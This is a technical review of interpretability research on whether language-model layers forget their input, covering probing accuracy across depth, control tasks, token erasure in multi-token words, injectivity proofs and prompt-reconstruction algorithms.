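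Voita and colleagues argue that training forces a network to forget its input, and that an untrained network is under no such pressure. This only partly fits Zhang and Bowman's result, because they tested the identity of neighbouring words, whereas the 2019 curves concern a position's own word. The trained networks that did worse than the random one also included those trained to reproduce their input, which they did almost perfectly. Their objective did not push them to forget the sentence as a whole. Training may have moved the information to other positions or stored it in a form that the classifiers could not easily read.

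In both trained and untrained LSTMs, the first layer was better than the second for identifying a word's immediate neighbours, while the second tended to be better for more distant words. This suggests that, at least in LSTMs, the architecture causes some of the loss of information about the input with depth.

The other result, on syntax, comes from *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax* (Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer, 2018), which trained classifiers on each layer of several four-layer networks. The classifiers predicted a word's part of speech and the types of the phrases containing it at three levels. The "parent" is the smallest phrase around the word, the "grandparent" is the next larger one, and the "great-grandparent" is the one after that. A separate classifier predicted whether two words were directly linked in the sentence's grammar. The table gives the accuracies in per cent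 for a pair of models that predicted words (one reading forwards, one backwards) and for a translation encoder.

| Property | Objective | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Predicting words | 90.9 | 93.6 | 93.0 | 91.7 |
| | Translation | 92.7 | 92.0 | 91.9 | 92.0 |
| Parent phrase | Predicting words | 87.2 | 92.3 | 91.4 | 90.0 |
| | Translation | 89.8 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 90.8 |
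| Grandparent phrase | Predicting words | 62.5 | 78.6 | 76.1 | 71.9 |
| | Translation | 70.7 | 73.1 | 75.7 | 77.8 |
| Great-grandparent phrase | Predicting words | 47.0 | 64.2 | 63.0 | 59.7 |
| | Translation | 56.3 | 59.1 | 63.0 | 67.5 |
| Direct link between words | Predicting words | 74 | 78 | 80 | 73 |
| | Translation | 73 | 63 | 63 | 63 |

The models that predicted words did best in the middle layers on every property. Blevins and colleagues suggested that the upper layers replace syntax with information about word probabilities. Voita and colleagues later gave a similar explanation. According to them, the translation encoder keeps improving up to its top layer because it only encodes its input and never switches to prediction.

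That description holds for the two larger phrases. But accuracy for the parent phrase hardly changed after the second layer, and accuracy for the part of speech was highest in the first. The ability to detect linked words fell by ten points after the first layer and never recovered. Without an independent measure of what translation needs, either outcome could fit the theory, because the loss could be explained by saying that translation doesn't need these links. The two networks also differed in their training text, vector size and other details, so their objectives may not fully explain the difference.

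A third network from the same study, a grammatical parser, is a clearer example of forgetting. Blevins and colleagues included the correct part of speech of every word in its input. A classifier could read the part of speech off the input layer with 99.9% accuracy, but the figure fell at each layer, to 89.6% at the top. Giving each word its most common part of speech would have scored 88.0%, so little of the supplied information was still readable at the top layer beyond what the word itself would suggest. Meanwhile, the accuracy for the great-grandparent phrase rose from 46.5% to 71.8%.

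### How far the results reach

The networks in the 2019 study were small, with six layers and, judging by their dimensions, about 35 million parameters, roughly half of them in the embeddings. A recovery in "the top two layers" therefore spans a third of the network. The 24-layer masked models showed the same kind of recovery in their last few layers, but the study of those models did not include next-token or translation models.

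Voita and colleagues also did not intervene on the information that the models forgot, for example by adding the input word's identity back into an upper layer and checking whether the prediction got worse. If it did, that would suggest that removing the word helps the network predict. If the prediction did not change, the word might fade only because later additions to the vector obscure it. The study shows that the fading varies with the objective, but it leaves both explanations open. It also did not use trained probes, with which later researchers studied how much of the input word remains readable at each layer.

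### A conjecture about pretraining

Voita and colleagues used their results to propose why masked models had been more successful than next-token models for pretraining, in which a model first learns from general text and then adapts to a specific task. They suggest that a next-token model's vectors represent the text on both sides of the current word poorly, because the upper layers discard information about the current and preceding words and the model has no access to the following ones. A masked model uses the text on both sides and recovers the current word in its upper layers.

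Zhang and Bowman's results support the point about the following words. With their largest training set, 63 million sentences, a model that read only forwards reached 84.9% on CCG supertags, compared with 93.1% for the pair of models that read in both directions. The random network that read in both directions also reached about 85%, so seeing the rest of the sentence helped about as much as training did on this task.

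The point about recovering the current word has less support. In *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, the model trained with mask symbols alone did best on most tests, yet it never regained the input word. Recovering the word therefore can't be a major reason why masked pretraining works, at least when the whole model can adapt to the new task. Voita and colleagues did not test how well their three models performed after pretraining, but later researchers compared the two objectives directly in this way.

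## How well probes recover the input word at each layer

Voita and colleagues checked which vectors lay close together to judge whether a layer still held the input word. A trained probe can recover the word even when the word has little effect on those distances. Later researchers applied such probes to larger models, and their results seem to conflict. At the top layer of the same BERT model, one linear probe recovered 93% of the input tokens, while another recovered 51% of the input words.

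### Choosing among the tokens of one input

The higher figure comes from *On Identifiability in Transformers* by Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019). They ran 408 pairs of sentences through BERT-Base, a masked model with 12 layers. For each layer, they trained a linear map to turn a token's vector back into its starting vector, which is the sum of the embeddings for the token, its position and the sentence it belongs to. The probe succeeded if the map's output was closer in direction to the token's own starting vector than to any other starting vector in the same input.

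Inputs averaged 58 tokens, so random guessing would succeed less than 2% of the time. The vectors stayed close to their starting points up to layer 4, after which the success rate without a trained map declined steadily. With the map, the probe still identified 93% of tokens at the last layer. A non-linear probe did about as well.

The starting vector includes the position, so a trace of the position could help the probe choose. This matters here because the sentences in each pair are worded similarly, so many words occur twice. But position is unlikely to explain the whole result, because Brunner and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that BERT loses much of this information after the third layer.

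How the vectors encode the token also changes with depth. A map trained on layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12. A map trained on layer 12 recovered 94% at that layer and did even better on most earlier layers. This suggests that the information still identifying a token in the top layers was already present in lower layers in much the same form, along with other information that later became unreadable.

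Brunner and colleagues also measured how much each input token influences a vector. They calculated how much a tiny change in each token's starting vector would alter the vector at a given layer, and expressed each token's effect as a share of the total. A token's median share of the influence on its own vector was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, 30% of the vectors were influenced more by another token than by their own.

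A linear probe can detect a small but consistent difference, so a token can be easy to identify from a vector even when it has a small share of the influence on that vector. The share of influence is therefore a poor guide to how much information about the input the vector has lost.

### Dictionary words in 25 models

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained some probes to predict a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", and others to predict its inflection, such as past tense or plural. They tested 25 models, from BERT to models with about 8 billion parameters, and used texts in six languages. When a model split a word into several tokens, they used the last token's vector.

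The English text contains 54,816 words, with 7,848 different dictionary forms and eight types of inflection. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the linear probes for dictionary forms at different depths, from the bottom of each network (0%) to the top (100%).

| Model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| BERT-Large | 89.6 | 82.0 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 53.1 |
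| DeBERTa V3 Large | 91.4 | 80.5 | 67.3 | 48.2 | 30.9 |
| GPT-2 Small | 84.0 | 73.7 | 67.1 | 61.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 90.6 | 82.7 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 98.0 | 92.8 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 77.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 94.4 | 81.7 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83.2 | 88.3 | 75.5 | 80.8 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.6 | 95.2 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |

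The first three are encoder-only models, which see the text on both sides of a word. The others are next-token models. The probe does worse at the top than at the bottom in every model. Accuracy for inflection, by contrast, stays at about 90% or higher at all five depths in every English model.

Li and Subramani suggest that the models keep inflection because it limits which word forms can appear, and keep less information about the exact word as the vectors take in context. They also point out a simpler explanation, that choosing among thousands of dictionary words is harder than choosing among eight inflections, and that rare words account for most of the errors.

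In the middle layers, probes trained on the output of the attention heads alone, before it joins the running sum, named the dictionary word only about 20% to 40% of the time, compared with 60% to 90% for probes on the full vector. A word's identity therefore seems to persist mainly because the running sum carries it upwards, rather than because attention keeps supplying it.

### What the control task measures

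A probe with many adjustable weights can reach high accuracy by memorising its training examples. To detect this, Li and Subramani used a control task, an idea from Hewitt and Liang (2019). They gave every word form a random label and trained an identical probe on these labels. In the real task, "walk", "walks" and "walked" share the label "walk". In the control task, their labels might be "table", "green" and "seven", so the probe has to memorise each one. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

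Halfway through BERT-Base's layers, the probe for dictionary words was 66.5% accurate, with a selectivity of 13.4 points. It was therefore 53.1% accurate on random labels, so memorising labels could account for most of its accuracy on the real ones. Li and Subramani describe the selectivity for dictionary words as close to zero, but in most of the English models it was between 10 and 17 points at this depth.

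Low selectivity weakens the claim that these models represent dictionary words. If a probe learns random labels almost as well as real ones, its success does not show that the network's vectors for "walk" and "walked" have anything in common. The fall in accuracy with depth therefore does not necessarily mean that the network loses a representation of the dictionary word. The vectors of each form may vary more with context in deeper layers, which makes a label harder to memorise from a few examples.

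The control task also tests word identity, because a probe has to recognise "walked" to give it its random label. Low selectivity therefore does not show that the identity of the word form is missing. In BERT-Base, accuracy on the control task fell from 76.4% at the bottom layer to 40.6% at the top.

The Chinese results make this clearer. Chinese words hardly change their form, and the Chinese text has 11,184 dictionary words and 11,237 word forms. The real task and the control task are therefore almost the same, and selectivity for the linear probes was within 0.3 points of zero. Yet the probe for Qwen2.5 7B was right 88% of the time at the bottom and 78% at the top. In Russian, which has almost three forms per dictionary word in this dataset, selectivity for the same model reached 22 points. (Turkish doesn't fit this pattern. It has about three forms per dictionary word, but the selectivity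 of Qwen2.5 7B was near zero there too. The Turkish dataset was the smallest of the six.)

The control task for inflection also helps to answer the objection about the number of labels. It replaces the true inflections with random labels, so a probe has to memorize a label for each word form. The table compares accuracy on the true inflections and on the random labels, in per cent, at the bottom and top of four models. The figures for random labels are the accuracy on true inflections minus selectivity.

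| Model | True inflection, bottom | True inflection, top | Random label, bottom | Random label, top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 93.4 | 95.1 | 58.6 | 34.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 92.9 | 91.5 | 64.0 | 36.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 94.2 | 95.3 | 92.5 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.2 | 96.2 | 87.1 | 46.5 |

Accuracy still fell sharply with only a few labels when those labels depended on the exact word form. So the number of labels can't be the only reason word identity fades while inflection does not. But the random task is still harder in another way, because the probe has to tell thousands of forms apart to do it well.

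### The same probes during training

Li and Subramani repeated their tests on versions of OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B saved at different points in training. The Pythia versions ran from the first training step to step 111,000 of 143,000, and the OLMo versions from step 5,000 to step 734,000 of 928,000.

Probes could already recover inflection easily from the earliest versions of both models. Accuracy for dictionary words was highest early in training and then declined, and it was also lower in deeper layers. After one step, a network has hardly changed from its random starting weights, so the Pythia result resembles Zhang and Bowman's finding that probes recover neighbouring words better from a random network than from a trained one.

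Meanwhile, selectivity for dictionary words, the gap between accuracy on real labels and accuracy on random ones, gradually increased. Since accuracy on real labels fell, accuracy on random labels must have fallen faster. Training thus made individual word forms harder to tell apart but preserved more of what the forms of one dictionary word have in common. This fits the idea that a network learns which distinctions to keep, although the experiment did not compare different objectives.

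### A low point in the middle layers

In the four newest next-token models in the table of dictionary words, accuracy falls towards the middle of the network, rises by the three-quarter mark and then drops towards the top. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, it is 69.4% at the halfway point, rises to 79.2% at the three-quarter mark and then drops to 72.8% towards the top.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern for the tokens themselves. They studied versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, along with two models adapted to represent whole texts for search and comparison. At each layer, their probe applied a linear map and a constant shift to a token's vector, then compared the result with the input embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The score for a token v was

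s(v) = cos(Wh + b, e(v))

where h is the vector, W and b are what the probe learns, and e(v) is the embedding of v. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Training began with a W that leaves the vector unchanged and slightly penalised departures from it, to discourage the probe from rearranging the vectors more than necessary.

The probe identified input tokens very accurately in the earliest layers and least accurately around the middle of the network. Its accuracy then rose partway back before falling again near the top.

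In Llama and Gemma, this recovery can't mean that the network restored information it had lost. Both are next-token models, in which a vector can regain a lost detail of its own word only if the preceding text implies it. The details that the probe reads at the higher layer must therefore mostly have been in the vector all along, in a form that a linear map could not use. A low point in probe accuracy can thus overstate how much a layer has lost. (Whether the exact input is recoverable from the vectors is a separate question.)

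Rizwan and colleagues also tested how much the wording of a sentence affects its representation. Each test used three texts, such as:

- **Original:** "Justin Fleming was originally from"
- **Paraphrase:** "Justin Fleming was native to"
- **Distractor:** "Andrew Durante is originally from"

At each layer, a text's representation was either the average of its token vectors or its last vector. The model passed if the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. The test included 125,000 comparisons in which the distractor usually names a different person or place, and it also used 4,752 image captions with subtler changes, such as "open pizza boxes" to "closed pizza boxes".

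The models failed most often in the middle layers, where the probe also identified tokens least accurately. Only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably, and even they often failed on the captions. The two models adapted for comparing texts were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different person, but still performed poorly when only a property or a relation changed.

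Wording has the most influence in the layers where individual words are hardest to identify. This is possible because the tests measure different things. Two texts that share most of their tokens can have similar vectors even if no linear map can identify the tokens exactly. So even where tokens are hard to identify, the layer hasn't necessarily switched from representing words to representing meaning. Rizwan and colleagues found that most measures of meaning also stagnated or got worse in these layers. The vectors are also geometrically compressed at about this depth, but whether that makes the tokens harder to identify is a separate question.

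### Words made of several tokens

A token is often not a meaningful unit. For example, Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) studied what happens to the identities of such tokens in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They trained linear probes on 428,000 tokens of varied text to identify the current token, the three before it or the next one, out of the whole vocabulary.

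On ordinary text in Llama 2, the probes gradually got worse across the layers at identifying the current and previous tokens, and better at predicting the next one. This matches what Voita and colleagues found in a much smaller next-token model.

Probe accuracy fell much more abruptly at the last token of a multi-token word or name. In "Star Wars", for example, probes on the vector at "Wars" quickly lost the ability to recover either "Star" or "Wars" in the early layers. The effect was much weaker at the earlier tokens of a name. Feucht and colleagues propose that the network combines the tokens into a representation of the whole word or name at the last token, and overwrites the information about individual tokens in the process.

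They checked whether the drop occurred because their probes were trained on too few names. Sequences from names and from other text were similarly rare in the training data, and the drop remained after they removed the few common sequences, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain it. The last vector of a name may still store its token in a different direction from most other vectors, where a probe trained on ordinary text would miss it.

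Feucht and colleagues also used the effect to search for words that a model treats as units. They scored sequences of tokens by how much the probes' confidence in the correct tokens dropped between layers 1 and 9. In Llama 2, 44.9% of the sequences they found in Wikipedia text were multi-token words or names, compared with only 5% in Llama 3. Even in Llama 2, the method found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the text, so a sharp loss of token identity is far from a reliable sign that a word has ended.

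Li and Subramani also used the last token of each word, but their probes had to identify the whole dictionary word. In Russian, the probe for Qwen2.5 7B was right only 31.5% of the time at the bottom of the network and 96.0% a quarter of the way up. In German, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 94.2%. The starting vector of a word's last token often doesn't identify the word, so the lower layers have to add information from its other tokens.

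The same vector can therefore lose information about its token while gaining information about the word containing it. We would expect this if the training objective determines which details matter, since "northeastern" is much more useful than "astern" for predicting the following text.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this process in an extreme case by splitting all words into single characters (*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*). They compared the vectors at each layer with the input embeddings of the whole vocabulary, and counted a normal token as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any position. At the best layer, they recovered 51% to 97% of the normal tokens, depending on the model and test.

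In Llama 3.2 3B, about a quarter of these tokens became readable in the early layers, and most of the rest only in the middle to late layers. Removing the recovered tokens from the vectors made the model's answers much worse when the removal started at an early layer, but made little difference when it was limited to the later layers. A word that becomes easy to read at a late layer may therefore no longer matter much for the task. The same could be true of the late recovery that Rizwan and colleagues found with normal tokens, but they did not test this.

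### Why the figures differ

The studies gave their probes tasks of very different difficulty.

| Study | What the probe identifies | Candidates | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunner and colleagues | The token's starting vector | About 58, from the same input | Slow decline, to 93% at the top |
| Li and Subramani | The dictionary word | Up to 7,848 in English | Decline to between 31% and 79%, often with a low point in the middle |
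| Rizwan and colleagues | The token | The whole vocabulary | Low point in the middle, partial recovery, then another decline |
| Feucht and colleagues | The token and its neighbours | 32,000 or 128,000 | Gradual decline, but abrupt at the end of multi-token words |

A probe's accuracy depends heavily on how many candidates it chooses among. Suppose a probe can tell from a vector only that its token is a past-tense verb of movement, and that 50 tokens in the vocabulary fit this description. A probe choosing among the whole vocabulary would be right about one time in 50. If "walked" is the only such verb in the sentence, a probe choosing among the words of that sentence would always be right. Picking one of 58 equally likely candidates takes 5.9 bits of information, while picking one of 32,000 takes 15.

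This explains much of the gap between 93% and 51% for BERT. The top-layer vectors may hold enough information to tell the words of one sentence apart, but not enough linearly decodable information to tell each word from thousands of others.

Probes also differ in whether they need training examples of every word. Brunner and colleagues, like Rizwan and colleagues, used probes that produce a vector and compare it with known embeddings, so they can identify a word that never occurred in their training text. The probes of Li and Subramani have a separate output for each dictionary word and need examples of each. Their English text contains an average of seven occurrences per word, and many words are much rarer, which can lower accuracy for rare words even if the vectors identify them clearly. Voita and colleagues avoided this problem by using only frequent tokens.

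A non-linear probe can in principle read everything a linear one can, and more. Halfway up BERT-Base, Li and Subramani's non-linear probe correctly identified 80.8% of dictionary words, compared with 66.5% for the linear one, so some of the information that seemed lost was still there in a form the linear probe couldn't read. At the top of Llama 3.1 8B, however, the non-linear probe scored only 56.8%, compared with 74.9% for the linear one. One likely reason is that the non-linear probe compresses the 4,096-entry vector into 64 numbers before choosing among thousands of words. A low score from a non-linear probe therefore doesn't prove that the information is gone.

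### Why encoder-only models show the steepest fall

Voita and colleagues found that a masked model recovers information about the identity of its input word in the top layers. But Li and Subramani found no such recovery in the encoder-only models they tested, which lost more of this information than the next-token models did.

Part of the explanation is that one of the three, DeBERTa V3, isn't a masked model in the usual sense. Microsoft trained it to detect replaced tokens. A smaller model fills in some positions of a text, and the main model then classifies each token as original or replaced. Because the target is a yes-or-no answer, the top layer doesn't have to provide the word itself. DeBERTa V3 also has by far the steepest fall, from 91.4% to 30.9%. This fits the claim that the training objective determines which information about the input fades, though DeBERTa V3 differs from BERT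 in other respects too.

Model size also matters. The encoder-only models are small, and a linear probe has fewer entries to use when vectors are shorter. BERT-Base and GPT-2 Small both have 12 layers and 768-entry vectors. Probe accuracy fell by 35 points in BERT-Base and by 31 in GPT-2 Small, so most of the contrast between the two kinds of model disappears when their sizes match.

Probe accuracy does not recover in BERT's top layers, and this remains unexplained. BERT's training includes the unchanged tokens that seem to produce a recovery in other masked models. But in BERT-Base, accuracy fell from 56.4% at three-quarters of the network's depth to 50.7% at the top, and the non-linear probe showed a similar decline.

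One possible reason is BERT's additional training task, judging whether one sentence follows another, which uses only the top-layer vector of a special marker at the start of the text. Brunner and colleagues suspect that this task changes the last layer, because maps trained on layer 11 worked much worse on layer 12. In versions of BERT further trained on similar tasks, the last layer changed the distances between vectors more than it had before this training, but hardly affected how well the researchers could match tokens by direction.

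Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, give an example from a BERT model trained to classify film reviews, which also relies on a single vector for its answer. At each layer, they looked for the vocabulary embedding nearest to the vector at the word "ashamed", without training a probe. Up to layer 9, the nearest was "ashamed" itself. At layer 10, it was a marker that separates sentences, and in the last two layers "ashamed" was no longer among the five nearest.

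The recovery may also be limited to frequent words. The evidence for it in Voita and colleagues' model comes from common tokens, whereas Li and Subramani included rare words, which caused most of their probes' errors. Running their probes at every layer on only BERT's most frequent words would show whether word frequency explains the difference.

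## Whether the input is destroyed or only harder to read

A probe may fail to find a word in a vector because the vector no longer depends on that word, or because the vector stores it in a form the probe can't read. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that the first case practically never occurs in a next-token model. If two prompts differ in even one token, the vectors at their last positions differ too, both before and after training. Because this mapping is injective, meaning that different prompts give different vectors, the last vector determines the entire prompt.

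Nikolaou and colleagues raise the strongest objection to the idea that networks forget their input. If a probe fails, they write, "it is not because the information is missing". They also argue that learning can't work purely by compressing the input from layer to layer.

### Why collisions almost never occur

Take the prompts "my dog is" and "my dog was". Let r(s; θ) be the top-layer vector at the last position of prompt s, in a network with weights θ. The squared distance between the two vectors is

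h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

which is zero only if the prompts collide. The proof establishes that hardly any weights make it zero:

1. A function is analytic if, around every point, a power series describes it exactly. Polynomials and exponentials are analytic, and so is anything built by adding, multiplying, dividing or nesting analytic functions, as long as nothing divides by zero. A transformer consists of such operations, so h is an analytic function of the weights.
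2. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume (a set of measure zero). For example, x² − y is zero along a curve in the plane, and a curve has no area.
3. Some weights keep the two prompts apart, so h is not zero everywhere. If the last tokens differ, as they do here, one can switch off the updates in all layers and give the two tokens different embeddings. If the prompts differ only earlier, one can set an attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first position where they differ.
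4. Training starts from random weights with a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian. The probability of hitting a set with no volume is zero. There are only finitely many prompts up to a model's maximum length, so this holds for all pairs of prompts at once.

Training then moves the weights in directions that depend on the data, and in principle it could move them to values that produce a collision. One step of gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η is the step size. Nikolaou and colleagues show that, for step sizes between 0 and 1, this update is locally reversible except on a set with no volume. It can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into a set with no volume, so the weights still have a continuous distribution after the step and the probability of a collision is still zero. The same holds for any finite number of steps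 and any choice of training batches.

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to the last position's vector at every layer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a further extension to the model's output, where different prompts almost surely produce different next-token probabilities.

### What the proof does not cover

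The proof applies only to models that read from left to right. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) describe the case of models that see both sides of a token as an open question. Such models include two of the three networks in the 2019 comparison, the masked model and the translation encoder.

The feed-forward step must also be analytic. All 18 recent models that Nikolaou and colleagues checked, including Llama 3 and GPT-2, meet this condition. Voita and colleagues based their networks on the original transformer, which does not meet it because it sets negative numbers to zero, creating a sharp corner in the function. Von Strauss expects such networks to behave in much the same way but does not include them in the formal result.

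The part about training assumes unlimited numerical precision and smooth updates. Von Strauss points out that gradient clipping and low-precision training, which are both common, can invalidate the argument.

One can also construct a collision on purpose by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding. Swapping one token for the other then changes nothing in any later vector. Ordinary training from random weights has zero probability of producing this exact match.

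### The search for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in trained models using 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other text. They compared the last vectors of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision. They found none in any model or layer.

They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting vectors. This test covered more than 343 billion pairs in Gemma 3 1B and again found no collisions.

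Another test addresses forgetting more directly. The researchers took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and added "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" to the end of each. The next word is "dog" whatever the passage was about, so a network that kept only what it needed for this prediction could drop the passage. The table gives the smallest distance between any two last vectors in this test and in the test with varied prompts.

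| Model | Prompts | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Varied | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Same ending | 0.046 | 0.733 | 6.227 |
| Mistral 7B | Varied | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Mistral 7B | Same ending | 0.012 | 0.265 | 3.494 |

The last vector still distinguished all 10,000 passages. (The varied prompts have smaller minimum distances partly because they include near-duplicates. The closest pairs were mostly pieces of code that differed only in blank lines at the end.)

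The distances grow with depth, but the prompts don't necessarily become easier to tell apart. Von Strauss found that the vectors also get longer in higher layers of Llama and Qwen models, and that the distance between hard-to-separate prompts stayed roughly the same from layer to layer relative to the average vector length. He also found that changing one token tends to move the last vector less in longer prompts, at least for the pairs that are hardest to separate.

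These tests cover a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, so they support the proof but don't replace it. They also don't measure how easy the differences are to read. A distance of 0.001 is enough to rule out a collision, even if no probe could use it.

### Reconstructing a prompt

If every prompt has its own vectors, the vectors should be enough to recover the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm, SIPIT, that does this using the vectors from every position at one layer.

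SIPIT works because each vector in a next-token model depends only on its own token and the earlier ones. Suppose the vocabulary is just a, b and c, and the hidden prompt is "a b". The algorithm runs the model on each of the three tokens and finds that only "a" reproduces the first vector. It then runs the model on "a a", "a b" and "a c", and finds that only "a b" reproduces the second.

Trying every token in a real vocabulary is slow, so SIPIT uses gradients to decide which candidates to try first. In GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 20 tokens of each of 100 prompts, averaging 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour. In versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, SIPIT again made no errors and tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

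SIPIT's method is very different from using a linear probe to read an earlier word off one vector. At each position, SIPIT is given all the earlier tokens and only has to identify the current one. It tries a candidate token, runs the model up to the vector's layer and checks whether the result matches, so even a minute difference between two candidates is enough to tell them apart. A linear probe is given one vector, without the preceding text, and has to identify the word in a single step.

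Working from the last vector alone would be far harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, SIPIT needs at most 20 × 50,000 = 1 million trials for a 20-token prompt. Trying whole prompts against the last vector could take 50,000²⁰ trials, or about 10⁹⁴. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovery from this vector is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. (Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, describes SIPIT as working from the last token's vector, but the algorithm needs one vector for each position.)

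In July 2026, Słowikowski and Majewski tested a different search method on 10-token prompts in GPT-2 Small. For each position, they started with an artificial embedding and gradually adjusted it until the model produced nearly the right top-layer vector. They then looked for real tokens with similar embeddings and checked whether one of them reproduced the vector. With up to 2,000 candidates per position, they recovered 66.9% of the prompts exactly. With up to 10,000 candidates and twice as many adjustment steps, they recovered 97.5%. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts they used to compare the methods, and it was much faster.

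The failures came from the search, since the correct token was usually among the nearby candidates. Most involved very common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close together in GPT-2. Names, numbers and technical terms were much easier to recover. Voita and colleagues used only frequent tokens in their clustering estimate. If common words were also close together in their networks, the estimate may understate how well those networks distinguished other words.

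### Why exact mutual information never falls

If every prompt has its own vector, knowing the vector removes all uncertainty about the prompt. In the notation of mutual information, H(X|Z) is 0, so

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z) = H(X)

at every layer. Suppose the last word of the prompt is "is", "are", "was" or "were" with equal probability. Its vector then holds exactly 2 bits about the word at the bottom of the network, in the middle and at the top. The falling curve that Voita and colleagues measured in their next-token model would be a flat line.

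The rising curve would also disappear. From the first layer onwards, the last vector determines the prompt, so it contains all the prompt's information about the next token. By this measure, the upper layers can't add any information about the next token, although in practice they improve the prediction a great deal. The proof also doesn't depend on which tokens the network is trained to predict, so exact mutual information can't show any effect of the training objective.

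For continuous inputs, the mutual information between input and representation is typically infinite. Suppose the input X can be any number between 0 and 1, and the representation is T = X/2. Doubling T recovers every decimal digit of X. Each digit carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and there are infinitely many digits. Kolchinsky and colleagues therefore advise adding noise to the representation or rounding it to make the mutual information finite. But the result depends on the amount of noise. In this example, halving a small amount of noise adds about 1 bit.

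The estimates for language models also change with depth only because they limit what the reader can see or do. The clustering estimate measures the information in a cluster label, a very coarse description of the vector. With 10,000 clusters, it can't exceed log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. The data processing inequality doesn't require this estimate to fall from layer to layer, even when all of a layer's vectors are taken together, because the network computes layer 3 from the full vectors of layer 2, not their cluster labels. A probe takes the whole vector as input but can apply only certain functions to it. Its average loss is at least as high as the true remaining uncertainty about X, so subtracting the loss from H(X) gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

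### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives these limited measures a theoretical basis. One of its motivating examples is an intercepted coded message that has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but from which someone who can't break the code learns nothing.

Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set of permitted readers, V. Applied to an input X and a vector Z, the definition is

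I_V(Z→X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|Z)

H_V(X) is the lowest average loss that any function in V can achieve when predicting the input X without the vector Z, and H_V(X|Z) is the lowest it can achieve with the vector. The difference between them is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, or the information that linear probes can extract if V contains only linear probes.

A small example shows how far the two can differ. Suppose a network represents two equally likely words by the numbers 0.500 and 0.501. A reader with perfect precision can always tell them apart, so the number carries exactly 1 bit. Now suppose the reader sees the number only after the addition of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best strategy is to choose the word whose number is closer, which means comparing the noisy value with 0.5005. The probability of being right is

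Φ(0.0005 / 0.1) = Φ(0.005) ≈ 0.502

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best reader is right about 50.2% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin, and the noisy number carries only about 0.00002 bits.

If a later layer multiplies the original numbers by 1,000 before the noise is added, they become 500 and 501, and the same reader is almost always right. The exact information stays at 1 bit, while the usable information rises from almost nothing to almost 1 bit. This is consistent with the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing can't create new information but can make existing information more usable. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that decrypting a message has the same effect.

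How much information about the input is usable also depends on what the reader knows. Bell added noise to the middle-layer vectors of Mistral 7B and tried to identify the right prompt among 500 candidates. Choosing the candidate with the closest vector worked only 7% of the time. Giving less weight to the 128 directions where Bell had concentrated the noise worked every time, but this requires knowing those directions. Clustering also relies on ordinary distance, so it can miss a word for the same reason.

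Bell's results also suggest that the surviving information about the prompt isn't all in tiny differences. If it were, a little noise should have hidden the prompt while barely changing the model's predictions. But in a wider test with 1,536 kinds and amounts of noise, none both hid the prompt moderately well and left the predictions moderately intact. However, the reader in this test had to choose among about 50,000 known texts, which takes only about 16 bits. A vector can contain that much information about a prompt even if not every word of the prompt is easy to read from it.

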